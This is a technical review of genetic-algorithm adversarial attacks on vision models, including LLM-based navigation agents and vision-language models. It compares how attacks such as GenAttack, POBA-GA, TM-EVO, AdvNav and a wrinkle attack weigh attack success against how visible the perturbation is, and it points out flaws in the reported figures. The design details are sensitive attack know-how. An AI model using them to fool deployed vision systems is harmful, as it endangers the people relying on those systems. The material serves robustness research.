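A limit of 0.05 is about 13 steps on a 255-step scale. Without the coarser grid and adaptive mutations, GenAttack needed a median of 97,493 queries on Inception v3, nearly nine times as many as with them.

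ZOO was a weak baseline by then. A newer gradient-estimating attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed 14,737 queries on Inception v3 with the same L∞ limit. GenAttack used 25% fewer, but its average L2 per pixel was about 21% higher (2.3 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁴), which Alzantot and colleagues attribute mainly to the coarser grid. Part of the saving in queries therefore came with a larger L2 perturbation, which the L∞ limit doesn't measure.

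GenAttack's advantage was clearer against defences that block gradients. When the ImageNet classifier reduced the colour depth of its input, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of images and ZOO on 8%. With JPEG compression, the figures were 89% and 0%, but GenAttack needed a limit of 0.15, or about 38 steps, so the change could be much more visible.

### Adding gradient estimates to the search

GenAttack's query counts are now mainly of historical interest, since recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. Agarwal and Pope (2024) later tried to reduce GenAttack's counts with *GenGradAttack*, which keeps its fitness function and selection but adjusts each child using an estimated gradient. The attack estimates this gradient by comparing the model's output for slightly higher and slightly lower input values.

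They report a median of 556 queries on MNIST, compared with 996 for GenAttack. On Inception v3, the median was 7,254, compared with 11,201 for GenAttack, and both attacks succeeded on every image. The difficulty of the target label still made a large difference. In two chosen examples, changing the label from German shepherd to miniature pinscher took 96 queries, while changing it from junco, a small bird, to home theatre took 5,986 and roughly doubled the L2 distance.

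The size of the improvement is uncertain, partly because the query counts are hard to reconcile with the method. An MNIST image has 784 values, so one full gradient estimate takes 1,568 queries, nearly three times the reported median for a whole attack. Either the attack estimates only part of the gradient or the count omits some queries. The published algorithm also mutates the original child instead of the adjusted one, which would discard the gradient step. GenAttack's success rate on MNIST is 100% in the abstract but 94.25% in the results table, so it is unclear whether the new method's success rate there is higher or lower.

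### How a plain genetic search performs today

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compared a standard evolutionary algorithm with six other gradient-free optimisers. All seven searched over every colour value, with a population of 500 and a software library's default settings. The attacks were untargeted, and the fitness included an adjustable penalty on L2.

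With a small penalty, the evolutionary algorithm had the highest success rate on CIFAR-10 at the two larger L∞ limits, fooling the classifier on 97.4% of images at 0.2 and 61.0% at 0.1. At 0.01, it fooled the classifier on only 2.6% of images, and no method did much better.

The higher success rates are weaker evidence of an effective search than they seem. A limit of 0.2 allows each value to change by up to 51 steps out of 255. Uniform random noise within that limit has a root-mean-square change of about 0.115 per value, and the algorithm's successful perturbations averaged 0.112, so evolution had hardly reduced their size. Without the L2 penalty, the algorithm succeeded on 57.1% of images, and every success seems to have come in the first generation, when the candidates were still random noise.

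GenAttack had reached a 96.5% success rate on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.05, on the harder task of making the classifier output a chosen label. The two studies attacked different classifiers, so the gap can't be attributed to the search alone, but it suggests that a default genetic algorithm is a poor guide to what a tuned one can do.

Zarzecki and Arabas also argue that the problem has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves. They ran a simple search that raises randomly chosen colour values until the label changes, then reduces each change as far as possible. Different random seeds produced perturbations of different sizes. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same procedure would also stop at many points on the boundary of a linear classifier, where there is only one smallest L2 perturbation. The experiment does show that an attacker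 who runs such a search once may get a larger perturbation than necessary.

### AdvNav and attacks on navigation

Genetic search can also find a single perturbation to use on many images. *AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) attacks navigation agents, which use camera images to follow written directions through simulated buildings. The attack applies the same perturbation to every image the agent sees. The perturbation is Perlin noise, a smooth random texture controlled by a few parameters, which the genetic algorithm evolves with a population of 10 over at most 20 rounds.

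In each round, AdvNav adds each candidate texture to the perturbation built so far and runs the agent along the whole route. If the agent leaves its normal route, the fitness depends on how far from the goal it stops and how inefficient its path is. If the agent stays on the route, the fitness depends on how close it came to choosing a wrong move at each step. AdvNav keeps the best addition if it strengthens the attack, and otherwise switches between adding and subtracting textures. The two best candidates become the parents of the next round.

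Evaluating one candidate therefore takes a complete journey with many queries. The average attack took 6.77 rounds, or about 68 journeys, and lasted three to four minutes.

AdvNav made HAMT, a transformer-based agent, fail on 49.7% of the routes it had completed without interference. A black patch in an optimised position caused failure on 38.7%, and tuned Gaussian noise on 19.1%. AdvNav also made MapGPT, which uses a general-purpose language model to choose its moves, fail on 66.0% of routes with Qwen3-VL and 87.3% with GPT-4V, a model from 2023. Its advantage over Gaussian noise was smaller against MapGPT, where the noise caused failure on 58.8% and 76.9% of routes respectively.

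Li and Jiang also tested how much evolution contributed. On a smaller set of routes with HAMT, random search succeeded on 23.4%. Evolving the textures without building up the perturbation over several rounds raised this to 26.6%, while accumulation with one fixed texture reached 38.3%. The full method reached 47.9%. Accumulation produced most of the improvement, and evolution added between 3 and 10 percentage points.

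In two sample scenes, AdvNav's images were closer to the originals by LPIPS than the other attacks' images were. Li and Jiang compare the look of AdvNav's images to haze or dust on the lens. The Perlin noise produces this look, and the genetic algorithm can only select among patterns of that noise.

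## Adding attack strength and image quality into one weighted score

GenAttack's fitness function rewards only attack strength. The simplest way to make a search prefer fainter perturbations as well is to subtract a measure of visibility:

F = w₁·strength − w₂·visibility

Strength might be the confidence margin, and visibility might be L2, MSE or LPIPS. With a quality measure such as SSIM, where higher is better, the designer adds the second term instead of subtracting it. The designer also chooses the positive weights w₁ and w₂. Each candidate gets a single score, so the rest of the genetic algorithm can stay as it is.

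### The weights as an exchange rate

Two candidates have the same fitness when w₁ times their difference in strength equals w₂ times their difference in visibility. The ratio w₂/w₁ is therefore the extra strength needed to offset each extra unit of visibility. With w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8, the ratio is 4, so a mutation that adds 0.01 to visibility improves the fitness only if it adds more than 0.04 to strength.

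Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking. Weights of 1 and 4 put the candidates in the same order as weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so some formulas drop one weight. Under softmax selection, the size of the weights also matters, because multiplying both by 5 has the same effect as dividing the temperature τ by 5.

A weighted sum also trades attack strength against visibility at the same rate for every candidate, whether or not it has fooled the model. Suppose both weights are 1, so the score is the margin minus the visibility. A successful candidate with a margin of 0.05 and a visibility of 0.30 scores −0.25, while a failed one with a margin of −0.10 and a visibility of 0.05 scores −0.15, so the failed attack ranks higher. Some fitness functions avoid this by counting visibility only after the attack succeeds, as POBA-GA does with its weight α.

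### Putting both terms on a common scale

An exchange rate means little until both quantities have comparable units. Take two perturbations meant to work on many images. The first fools the model on 90% of them and changes every colour value by 8 steps out of 255. The second fools it on 30% and changes every value by 4 steps. With strength measured by success rate, visibility by MSE and both weights set to 1, the scores depend on how the program stores the pixels:

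| Pixel scale | Stronger perturbation | Fainter perturbation | No perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 0.9 − 64 = −63.1 | 0.3 − 16 = −15.7 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 − 0.00098 ≈ 0.899 | 0.3 − 0.00025 ≈ 0.300 | 0 |

On the first scale, unchanged images score better than either attack. On the second, visibility has almost no effect on the score. The program runs normally in both cases, so the designer may not notice that one term dominates.

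The usual precaution is to rescale each term to run from 0 to 1. TU Delft's *Multi-objective optimization using scipy*, a course page, recommends finding or estimating each term's lower and upper bounds first. The rescaled value is (value − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound). In their wrinkle attack, Hu and colleagues similarly normalise the attack score before combining it with SSIM and LPIPS.

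Rescaling doesn't guarantee a fair balance, because selection depends on the differences between candidates rather than the size of each term. If visibility can reach 1 but every candidate in the population scores between 0.02 and 0.03, visibility can change the difference in fitness between two candidates by at most 0.01 times its weight. A designer can check this by printing the spread of each weighted term in the first few generations.

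### What happens when the weight varies a thousandfold

In their comparison of seven optimisers, Zarzecki and Arabas used the fitness

F = −log p − α·‖δ‖₂²

where p is the model's probability for the true label and α is the weight on visibility. They tried values of α from 0 to 100. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.2. "Change" is the root-mean-square change per colour value, averaged over successful attacks. SHADE is a self-adjusting form of differential evolution, another population search, and the Grey Wolf Optimizer is a third.

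| α | Genetic algorithm: success | Change | SHADE: success | Change | Grey Wolf: success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 0.112 | 89.6% | 0.118 | 62.3% | 0.147 |
| 1 | 92.2% | 0.111 | 76.6% | 0.101 | 79.2% | 0.154 |
| 10 | 75.3% | 0.106 | 72.7% | 0.082 | 77.9% | 0.112 |
| 100 | 63.6% | 0.101 | 71.4% | 0.084 | 79.2% | 0.113 |

Raising the weight α from 0.1 to 100 lowered the genetic algorithm's success rate by 34 percentage points and made the perturbation only 10% smaller. For SHADE, the same increase lowered the success rate by 18 points and made the perturbation 28% smaller. The Grey Wolf Optimizer succeeded more often and made smaller changes with α at 100 than at 0.1, so its search at 0.1 was far from the best available trade-off.

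The relative scale of the two terms explains much of the genetic algorithm's result. At this limit, its random starting noise has an L2 norm of about 6.4, which varies by only about 0.05 between candidates. The published formula squares the norm, but the reported fitness values match the plain norm. An ordinary difference in noise therefore shifts the fitness by about 0.005 when α is 0.1 and by about 5 when α is 100. Cutting the true label's probability a hundredfold raises the fitness by only 4.6, so at α = 100 chance differences in noise can outweigh almost any progress in fooling the model. The 63.6% success rate is only 6.5 percentage points above the 57.1% achieved without a penalty.

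The attack sometimes succeeded more often under a heavier penalty. At an L∞ limit of 0.1, the genetic algorithm's success rate rose from 61.0% to 81.8% as α went from 0.1 to 1, then fell to 52.0% and 33.8% as α increased further. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 77 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but a rise of 20 points is harder to attribute to chance. An attacker who tests only one weight can't tell from the result whether a larger or smaller one would work better.

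### A balanced candidate that no weights select

Even with well-scaled terms and a perfect search, a weighted sum can't reach some good compromises. Suppose a search has found three candidates, scored from 0 to 1 for strength and for image quality:

| Candidate | Strength | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.95 |

None of them beats another on both measures, so each is a defensible choice. An attacker who needs at least 0.6 on both has to take B. Now let w be the weight on strength and 1 − w the weight on quality:

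| w | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.565 | 0.630 | 0.785 | C |
| 0.45 | 0.648 | 0.645 | 0.703 | C |
| 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.650 | 0.675 | A and C |
| 0.55 | 0.703 | 0.655 | 0.648 | A |
| 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.670 | 0.565 | A |

B never has the best score, because it beats A only if w is below 0.444 and beats C only if w is above 0.538. As w increases, the best choice changes from C to A.

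A graph with strength on one axis and quality on the other shows why. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. As this line slides outwards, the last candidate it touches has the highest score. At B's strength of 0.70, the line through A and C has a quality of 0.65. B's quality is 0.60, so B lies below that line, and A or C scores higher whatever the weights. With a quality of 0.66, B would lie above the line and win at equal weights.

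Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, give a similar geometrical argument for the general case. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one aim without doing worse on the other. Varying the weights can produce points from every part of the front only if the front is convex, which for two scores to be maximised means that it bulges outwards. If part of the front curves inwards, no choice of weights will find the candidates there.

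In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) reject the weighted sum partly for this reason. They write the sum as weighted expected misclassification minus weighted MSE, and object that finding good weights takes extensive experimentation. Their attack limits visibility instead. How much the geometrical objection matters depends on the shape of the front for the model and image, which an attacker rarely knows beforehand.

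The scores can also be multiplied. The products for A, B and C are 0.38, 0.42 and 0.38, so B wins. *MS-GAGA* (2025), an attack on systems that detect fake images, uses a product to choose between two versions of each batch of adversarial images. For every detector and every image, it multiplies SSIM by 1 if the attack succeeded and by 0 if it failed, then adds up the results. A failed attack therefore adds nothing to the total, however good the image looks, whereas a weighted sum would still give it credit for image quality.

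The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ranking candidates by a product is the same as ranking them by an equally weighted sum of logarithms. B has the highest product because the trade-off curve bends outwards at B on a logarithmic scale. The scale therefore affects both which candidates a weighted sum can select and how much each term counts.

### TM-EVO and weights that adapt

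A designer can set the weights equal, test many combinations, or let them change while the search runs. TM-EVO (Triple-Metric EvoAttack) changes them during the search. *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and give it a label and a confidence score. TM-EVO extends EvoAttack, a genetic attack by Chan and Cheng that adapted GenAttack to detectors and used only the confidence scores as fitness.

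TM-EVO's fitness is a weighted sum of three terms, and lower is better:

fitness = w₁·M₁ + w₂·M₂ + w₃·M₃

- M₁ is the detector's average confidence in the objects of the original picture.
- M₂ is the number of altered pixels divided by the number of pixels inside the objects' boxes.
- M₃ is the L2 distance from the original, divided by the original's distance from an all-black or all-white image, whichever is further away.

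The division puts all three terms on roughly a 0-to-1 scale, so that no term dominates the score. M₁ measures attack strength, while M₂ and M₃ measure visibility, M₂ by how many pixels change and M₃ by how large the overall change is.

The weights start at 0.1 for confidence and 0.9 for each of the other terms, which strongly favours faint changes. Removing all confidence in every object would lower the first term by at most 0.1, and altering about 11% of the pixels in the boxes adds about 0.1 through M₂ alone. If the weights stayed fixed, any attack that needs more pixels than that would score worse than the untouched photograph, and the search would move back towards it.

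TM-EVO therefore raises w₁, the weight on confidence, by 5% and lowers w₂ and w₃ by 5% after 10 generations without a better fitness. If these are relative changes, w₁ overtakes the other weights after 22 adjustments, which takes at least 220 generations at one adjustment every 10 generations. If they are steps of 0.05, the weights become equal after eight adjustments, or at least 80 generations. The search runs for at most 400 generations, so the two readings give quite different attacks.

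The weights also affect when the search ends. In each generation, TM-EVO checks whether the candidate with the best fitness is a successful attack. A noisier candidate that already fools the detector doesn't end the search until the weights have shifted far enough to rank it first.

Each new candidate also goes through a noise-reduction step:

1. Choose some of the altered pixels, initially with a probability of 0.3.
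2. Restore those pixels to their original values.
3. Run the detector on the result.
4. Keep the cleaned version if M₁ is unchanged and both M₂ and M₃ are lower. Otherwise, go back to the version before cleaning.

The probability falls by 2% at each plateau. This step removes changes that contribute nothing to the attack. Crossover and mutation remove them only by chance. The step requires one extra query for each candidate it cleans.

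McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues compared TM-EVO with EvoAttack on five pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and five from KITTI, which contains street scenes recorded from cars. They attacked two detectors: Faster R-CNN, a convolutional network, and DETR, which adds a transformer. Each method made five attempts per picture and detector, with a population of 32. Both succeeded every time, so the comparison concerns only noise and running time:

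| Detector and pictures | TM-EVO's L2 compared with EvoAttack | Running time compared with EvoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DETR, COCO | Almost identical | Similar |
| DETR, KITTI | 10.2% higher | Similar |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 30.9% lower (average of both sets) | 111.9 seconds shorter |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 30.9% lower (average of both sets) | 112.4 seconds longer |

Across all four combinations, TM-EVO altered 60.8% fewer pixels on average, a statistically significant difference, but the reduction in L2 was much smaller. L2 grows with the square root of the number of equal changes, so removing 60.8% of the altered pixels without changing the others would lower it by about 37%. The reduction on Faster R-CNN was close to that. If the same share of pixels disappeared on DETR with KITTI, where L2 was higher, the remaining changes must have been about 1.8 times as large on average. TM-EVO's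 images there would then have fewer altered pixels, but those pixels would be more conspicuous.

The comparison supports the claim that TM-EVO changes fewer pixels than EvoAttack, but it can't show that adaptive weights are the cause. EvoAttack's fitness doesn't measure noise, and McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues did not test the new fitness, the weight changes and the noise reduction separately. The noise reduction alone might explain most of the difference in changed pixels. They also infer from the L2 results that DETR's transformer makes it harder to attack with fainter changes, but ten pictures and two detectors are weak evidence for that.

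An attack also counts as successful once the detector finds no object with more than 0.9 confidence. A car detected with 0.89 confidence therefore counts as hidden, even though many real systems would act on that detection.

### What adaptive weights can and cannot fix

With TM-EVO, the designer doesn't have to guess the final weights, but the fitness is still a weighted sum at every moment. With the three candidates above, a schedule that started by favouring quality would rank C highest at first and A highest later, but would never rank B highest. The population might pass near B as the weights changed, but the fitness function wouldn't keep it there.

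Kim and de Weck (2005) developed an adaptive weighted-sum method that can find solutions in the parts of a Pareto front that curve inward. It changes the weights, focuses on unexplored regions of the front, and adds inequality constraints there. In the example, changing the weights alone would not make B the winner, but requiring strength and quality to both be at least 0.5 would, because it would exclude A and C.

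Adaptive weights can also balance two measures of attack strength. *UniAda* (2026) attacks driving systems that turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration, and gives more weight to whichever error, steering or acceleration, is contributing less to the perturbation. This stops the attack from disrupting only one of them, but doesn't make the perturbation harder to see.

### Several quality measures in one sum

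A designer who doubts that L2 captures visibility can add more measures of image quality. Khormali, Nyang and Mohaisen (2020) combined four terms in an attack called FAQ, presented in *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality*. They did this partly because automated systems may reject poor-quality images before classifying them, so an attack could fail even if no person saw the image.

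FAQ is a white-box attack. It uses the model's gradients to find the most influential pixels, typically under 10% of the image, and then searches for the best change to each with particle swarm optimisation. In this method, 300 candidates move through the space of possible changes, steering towards the best positions that they and their neighbours have found. The attack minimises a weighted sum of:

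- the size of the perturbation, in L2, with a weight of 0.4
- the difference in the number of edges, meaning lines where the brightness changes sharply, with a weight of 0.2
- the L2 norm of the perturbation's Fourier transform, which describes the change as a mixture of coarse and fine waves, with a weight of 0.2
- the difference between the two images' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of edges in each region, with a weight of 0.2

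Khormali and colleagues describe the first term as the objective for misclassification, but in their algorithm it is the distance between the altered image and the original. All four terms therefore measure visibility or quality. The attack calculates the sum only for candidates that have already changed the label, so the weights don't balance misclassification against either.

The terms are also on very different scales. Multiplying the average results by the weights gives each term's share of the total for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and for CIFAR-10:

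| Term | Weight | Fashion-MNIST value | Weighted | CIFAR-10 value | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 1.28 |
| Edges | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Fourier | 0.2 | 82.1 | 16.42 | 36.2 | 7.24 |
| HOG | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.22 |

Unless the software rescales the terms, the Fourier term makes up 91% of the total on Fashion-MNIST and 77% on CIFAR-10, despite its nominal weight of 0.2. On Fashion-MNIST, a 10% change in the Fourier term is larger than the other three terms combined.

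The Fourier term may not add new information. By Parseval's theorem, the L2 norm of a full Fourier transform equals the L2 norm of the perturbation times a constant, which is 28 for a 28×28 image. The Fashion-MNIST figures nearly fit, since 28 × 2.9 is about 81. If the software follows the published formula, the attack is mostly minimising ordinary L2. The CIFAR-10 results don't fit, because adding the three quality terms lowered the Fourier value from 56.2 to 36.2 while L2 rose from 3.1 to 3.2. The software may therefore calculate something else.

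The four-term version of FAQ improved all three added measures on every dataset, compared with a version that used only the first term. The gains were slight on Fashion-MNIST but large on CIFAR-10, where the edge difference fell from 5.06 to 3.3 and the HOG difference from 1.53 to 1.1. On larger photographs from Google's Open Images collection, the edge difference halved, but the share of altered pixels, which the sum leaves out, rose from 2.75% to 6.34%.

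Khormali and colleagues also showed altered images to 70 people, who chose the correct label for 94.4% of the CIFAR-10 images and 73.6% of the traffic signs. This tests whether people can still recognize what the images show, but not whether they notice the changes or whether the added terms made the changes harder to notice.

### When "invisibility" measures attack strength

The names of the terms can hide what a fitness function rewards. You, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, attack models that estimate optical flow, the movement of each pixel between two video frames. They fixed nine infrared lamps to a moving plate and used a genetic algorithm to choose the brightness of each lamp. A small neural network then learned from the results to set the lamps in real time. The algorithm maximises

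fitness = α·invisibility + β·imperceptibility + flash

The first two terms both score the model's output, although their names suggest a penalty on changes that people can see. "Invisibility" approaches 1 when the estimated flow is blank, meaning the model detects no movement. "Imperceptibility" is 1 minus the average variance of the flow within small windows, and You and colleagues use it to measure how hard the true movement is to recover. The flash term rewards large changes in lamp brightness from one frame to the next. All three terms reward a stronger attack, and the weight on visibility to people is zero in the notation above.

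The attack relies on infrared light for concealment because human eyes are not sensitive to it. This is a reasonable way to hide a perturbation, but the genetic algorithm does not contribute to it, and You and colleagues did not test it with human observers.

For the same reason, their "invisibility" scores are easy to misread as near-perfect stealth. In a test with different settings of the flow model RAFT, the attack scored between 0.91 and 0.94, but the model already scored between 0.81 and 0.90 without any attack, presumably because most of the scene was not moving. In a separate test, removing the "imperceptibility" term lowered the "invisibility" score on RAFT from 0.900 to 0.888, a difference smaller than the reported variation of 0.027.

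## Rewarding image quality only after the attack succeeds

A weighted sum penalises visible changes even in candidates that don't fool the model yet, although a barely visible perturbation is of no use to the attacker if it fails. A staged fitness function scores failed candidates mainly on how close they are to fooling the model. Once a candidate succeeds, its score also rewards a less visible perturbation.

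Many attacks have no second stage. The attack in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) scores untargeted candidates only by −log p, where p is the probability of the true label. It stops at the first successful perturbation, however visible that is. A staged search continues from there to look for a less visible one.

### POBA-GA's two formulas

POBA-GA is an early example of a staged attack. For untargeted attacks, its fitness is:

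- margin, if the candidate fails
- margin − α · (Z ÷ Zmax), if the candidate succeeds

The margin is the difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Z measures visibility, and Zmax is the highest Z in the population when the attack first succeeds. Z ÷ Zmax is therefore the visibility of a candidate's perturbation relative to the most visible one in that generation. The weight α sets how much this ratio counts. With α = 3, reducing Z by a third of Zmax improves fitness as much as raising the margin from 0 to 1.

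The other steps of the algorithm let the noise shrink gradually. Mutation multiplies a few of the existing changes by random numbers between 0 and 2, which can weaken or strengthen them. The algorithm then keeps only the fittest candidates from the parents and children combined.

### Measuring visibility with an S-shaped curve

Chen and colleagues designed Z because they believe L2 misjudges how noticeable a change is. They altered 30 pixels of a 50×50 image by different amounts to make nine pictures. In their view, the two faintest pictures look alike and so do the three strongest, but the fifth and sixth clearly differ. L0 is 30 for all nine, and L2 rises in proportion to the change, without a jump between the fifth and sixth. They also reject L∞ because they say it can't compare the pictures, but here it equals the size of the change and ranks them as L2 does.

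Z uses the sigmoid function σ, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

Z = sum over all pixels of [σ(a·|δ| − b) − σ(−b)], where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

Here |δ| is the change to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and b determine where the curve is steep. The subtracted term ensures that an unaltered pixel adds nothing. Chen and colleagues use a = 10 and b = 5.8 to approximate human vision, but a = 15 and b = 3 to guide the search, where changes generally stay below 0.43. A single pixel contributes:

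| Change to the pixel | Z with the vision settings | Z with the search settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.135 |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 0.453 |
| 0.4 | 0.139 | 0.905 |
| 0.6 | 0.547 | 0.950 |
| 0.8 | 0.897 | 0.952 |

The two versions weight the same changes differently. Going from 0.4 to 0.6 roughly quadruples Z with the vision settings but raises it by only 5% with the search settings, so the argument about human vision doesn't support the version that guides the attack. That argument is also based on the researchers' own impression of nine pictures rather than a test with viewers. Like L2, Z doesn't account for what surrounds each altered pixel.

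Chen and colleagues tested the search version by attacking VGG19 with either Z or L2 as the visibility term. Both attacks succeeded on 96% of images after 5,000 queries. The average L2 per pixel was 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ with Z and 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ with L2, so Z produced perturbations that were 25% smaller even when measured by L2. Chen and colleagues explain that Z enlarges the differences between candidates, which speeds up the search for smaller perturbations.

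L2 with a larger α might have done as well as Z. Reducing a change from 0.2 to 0.1 halves its L2 but cuts its Z by 70%, so the same α rewards the reduction more when the search uses Z. The result shows that Z worked better at one setting on one classifier, but not that its S-shape is the reason.

### Choosing α

Chen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet photographs. As α increased, the perturbations became smaller and the margins of the successful attacks fell. They chose α = 3 because Z hardly decreased beyond that point, while the margin was still about 0.9. At that margin the classifier is almost certain of the wrong label, so the attacks still had a lot of strength to trade for a fainter change.

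They also report that α generally does not change the success rate, because visibility does not affect the score until the attack succeeds. With a weighted sum, however, a heavy visibility penalty can prevent the attack from succeeding.

In another run, with α = 10 and 54,000 queries, the L2 per pixel fell to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ with no loss in success rate. This was about one eighteenth of the usual figure for VGG19, but the run used about 14 times as many queries, so some of the improvement probably came from the longer search rather than the larger α.

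### What POBA-GA achieved

The main comparison used 250 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers from the mid-2010s. The results for VGG19 were typical:

| Attack | Success rate | L2 per pixel | Queries in total | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POBA-GA | 96% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,786 | 536 |
| AutoZOOM | 100% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,647 | 1,686 |
| ZOO | 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 235,272 | Not given |
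| Boundary Attack | 72% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 125,000 | Not given |

AutoZOOM is a version of ZOO that needs far fewer queries. The Boundary Attack uses only the model's output label and moves along the decision boundary. It produced much fainter perturbations than POBA-GA, but it used 33 times as many queries and failed more often.

POBA-GA used about 14% of its queries to fool VGG19 and the other 86% to improve the successful attack. An attacker limited to few queries could stop early and accept a more visible perturbation. In a test on Google's commercial image-recognition service, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 queries on one photograph. The service's confidence in the wrong label, "eggs", rose from 64% to 83% as the perturbation shrank, so some early refinements can make an attack both stronger and less visible.

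Chen and colleagues overstate how small POBA-GA's perturbations are. They write that on ImageNet the perturbations are at most a fifth of the size of ZOO's and AutoZOOM's, but in their own figures they are 38% to 61% of the size of ZOO's and 24% to 31% of AutoZOOM's. The L2 of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for VGG19 is also more than three times the 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ from the test of Z, although the attack, classifier and measure are nominally the same. The test of Z used 5,000 queries instead of 3,786, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap.

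POBA-GA can also attack a model that returns only a label. It estimates the confidence scores by adding random noise to each candidate 100 times and counting the labels that come back. On VGG19, this reduced the success rate from 98% to 73% and raised the number of queries needed for the first success from 536 to 6,276.

A targeted version succeeded on 80% to 84% of 50 images, depending on the classifier. Its published fitness is the target class's probability minus the true class's probability, minus α·Z, and it subtracts α·Z both before and after the attack succeeds. The average fitness was 0.53 and the average Z was 3.846, which is possible only if α is below about 0.12. The value α = 3 therefore doesn't apply to the targeted formula, which doesn't divide Z by Zmax.

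### When a failed attack scores higher than a successful one

Switching formulas doesn't guarantee that successful candidates rank first. With α = 3, POBA-GA gives these scores:

| Candidate | Margin | Relative size | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow failure | −0.10 | Not counted | −0.10 |
| Clear failure | −0.90 | Not counted | −0.90 |
| Large success | 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.60 |
| Small success | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
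| Decisive success | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The large success ranks below both failures. Its score was just under 0 before it crossed the boundary, where the penalty of 1.80 applied all at once. Any success with a relative size above two thirds scores less than −1, which is worse than every possible failure.

This can undo the search's progress. Because only the fittest parents and children survive, failed candidates could displace the first successful one within one generation. The negative scores also disrupt POBA-GA's roulette selection. When the search ends, the published algorithm returns the candidate with the highest fitness, which could be a failed one.

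POBA-GA's reported success rates of 95% to 100% for untargeted attacks suggest that this did not happen often. Small successful perturbations may appear early enough to spread through the population, or the software may rank candidates differently from how the published formula would.

### Ranking every success first

Engineers face the same problem when they search for a cheap design that must also be safe. Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a widely used solution in 2000. In the terms of *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018), a candidate is "feasible" if it meets all the requirements, and the algorithm compares any two candidates as follows:

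1. If both are feasible, choose the one with the better objective score.
2. If only one is feasible, choose that one.
3. If neither is feasible, choose the one that violates the requirements least.

In an adversarial attack, a candidate is feasible if it fools the model. Its objective score measures how faint the perturbation is, and its violation is how far the margin falls below zero. Tournament selection can apply the rules directly because it only requires determining which candidate is better.

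Other selection methods need a number for each candidate. *Variable Functioning and Its Application to Large Scale Steel Frame Design Optimization* (2022) describes Deb's solution, which bases the scores of all infeasible candidates on the worst feasible one. An attacker could calculate a failure's fitness by adding its negative margin to the lowest fitness among the successes. In the table above, the lowest success scores −1.60, so the narrow failure would score −1.70 and the clear failure −2.50.

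*Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (2026) uses the same two-stage ranking. At the end of the search, it recommends only a feasible design, or nothing if the search found none. An attack program can do the same by keeping a separate record of the least visible successful attack so far.

Giving successes strict priority can also undervalue near misses. *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* (2023) objects that a candidate just outside the feasible region ranks below every feasible one, however good its objective score. In an attack, a very faint perturbation with a margin of −0.01 would rank below a glaring one with a margin of 0.02, even though one small mutation might turn the faint one into the best attack in the population.

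The ε-constrained method, which *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques* also describes, relaxes the definition of a feasible solution. An attacker might at first count every margin above −0.05 as a success, which would let near misses with faint perturbations reproduce, and later raise the threshold to 0. POBA-GA's formula also preserves these near misses, but only as a side effect, since it gives the same advantage to failures nowhere near the boundary.

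### The wrinkle attack

With their wrinkle attack, from March 2026, Hu and colleagues test whether creases like those in paper or cloth can mislead vision-language models. The attack's staged fitness function ranks all successes above all failures.

The attack simulates a wrinkled surface by combining large, medium and small ripples with randomly placed centres. It shifts parts of the image according to the surface's slope, then adjusts the brightness according to the surface's height. The genetic algorithm evolves the settings for the ripples, shifts and brightness.

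The fitness depends on two scores between 0 and 1. The attack score is −log p, where p is the probability of the true label, rescaled to that range. The quality score combines SSIM and LPIPS:

quality = 0.3 · SSIM + 0.7 · (1 − LPIPS)

The fitness is then:

- 0.7 · attack score + 0.3 · quality, if the candidate fails
- 1 + η · quality, if the candidate succeeds

The constant η (eta) ranges from 0 to 1. A failure with an attack score of 0.8 and a quality of 0.9 scores 0.83. With η = 0.5, a success with a quality of 0.5 scores 1.25, and one with a quality of 0.7 scores 1.35. As long as both component scores stay in their intended range, failures score at most 1 and successes at least 1. The successes rank in the same order for any η above 0, but the value of η can affect their chances of becoming parents under methods such as roulette selection.

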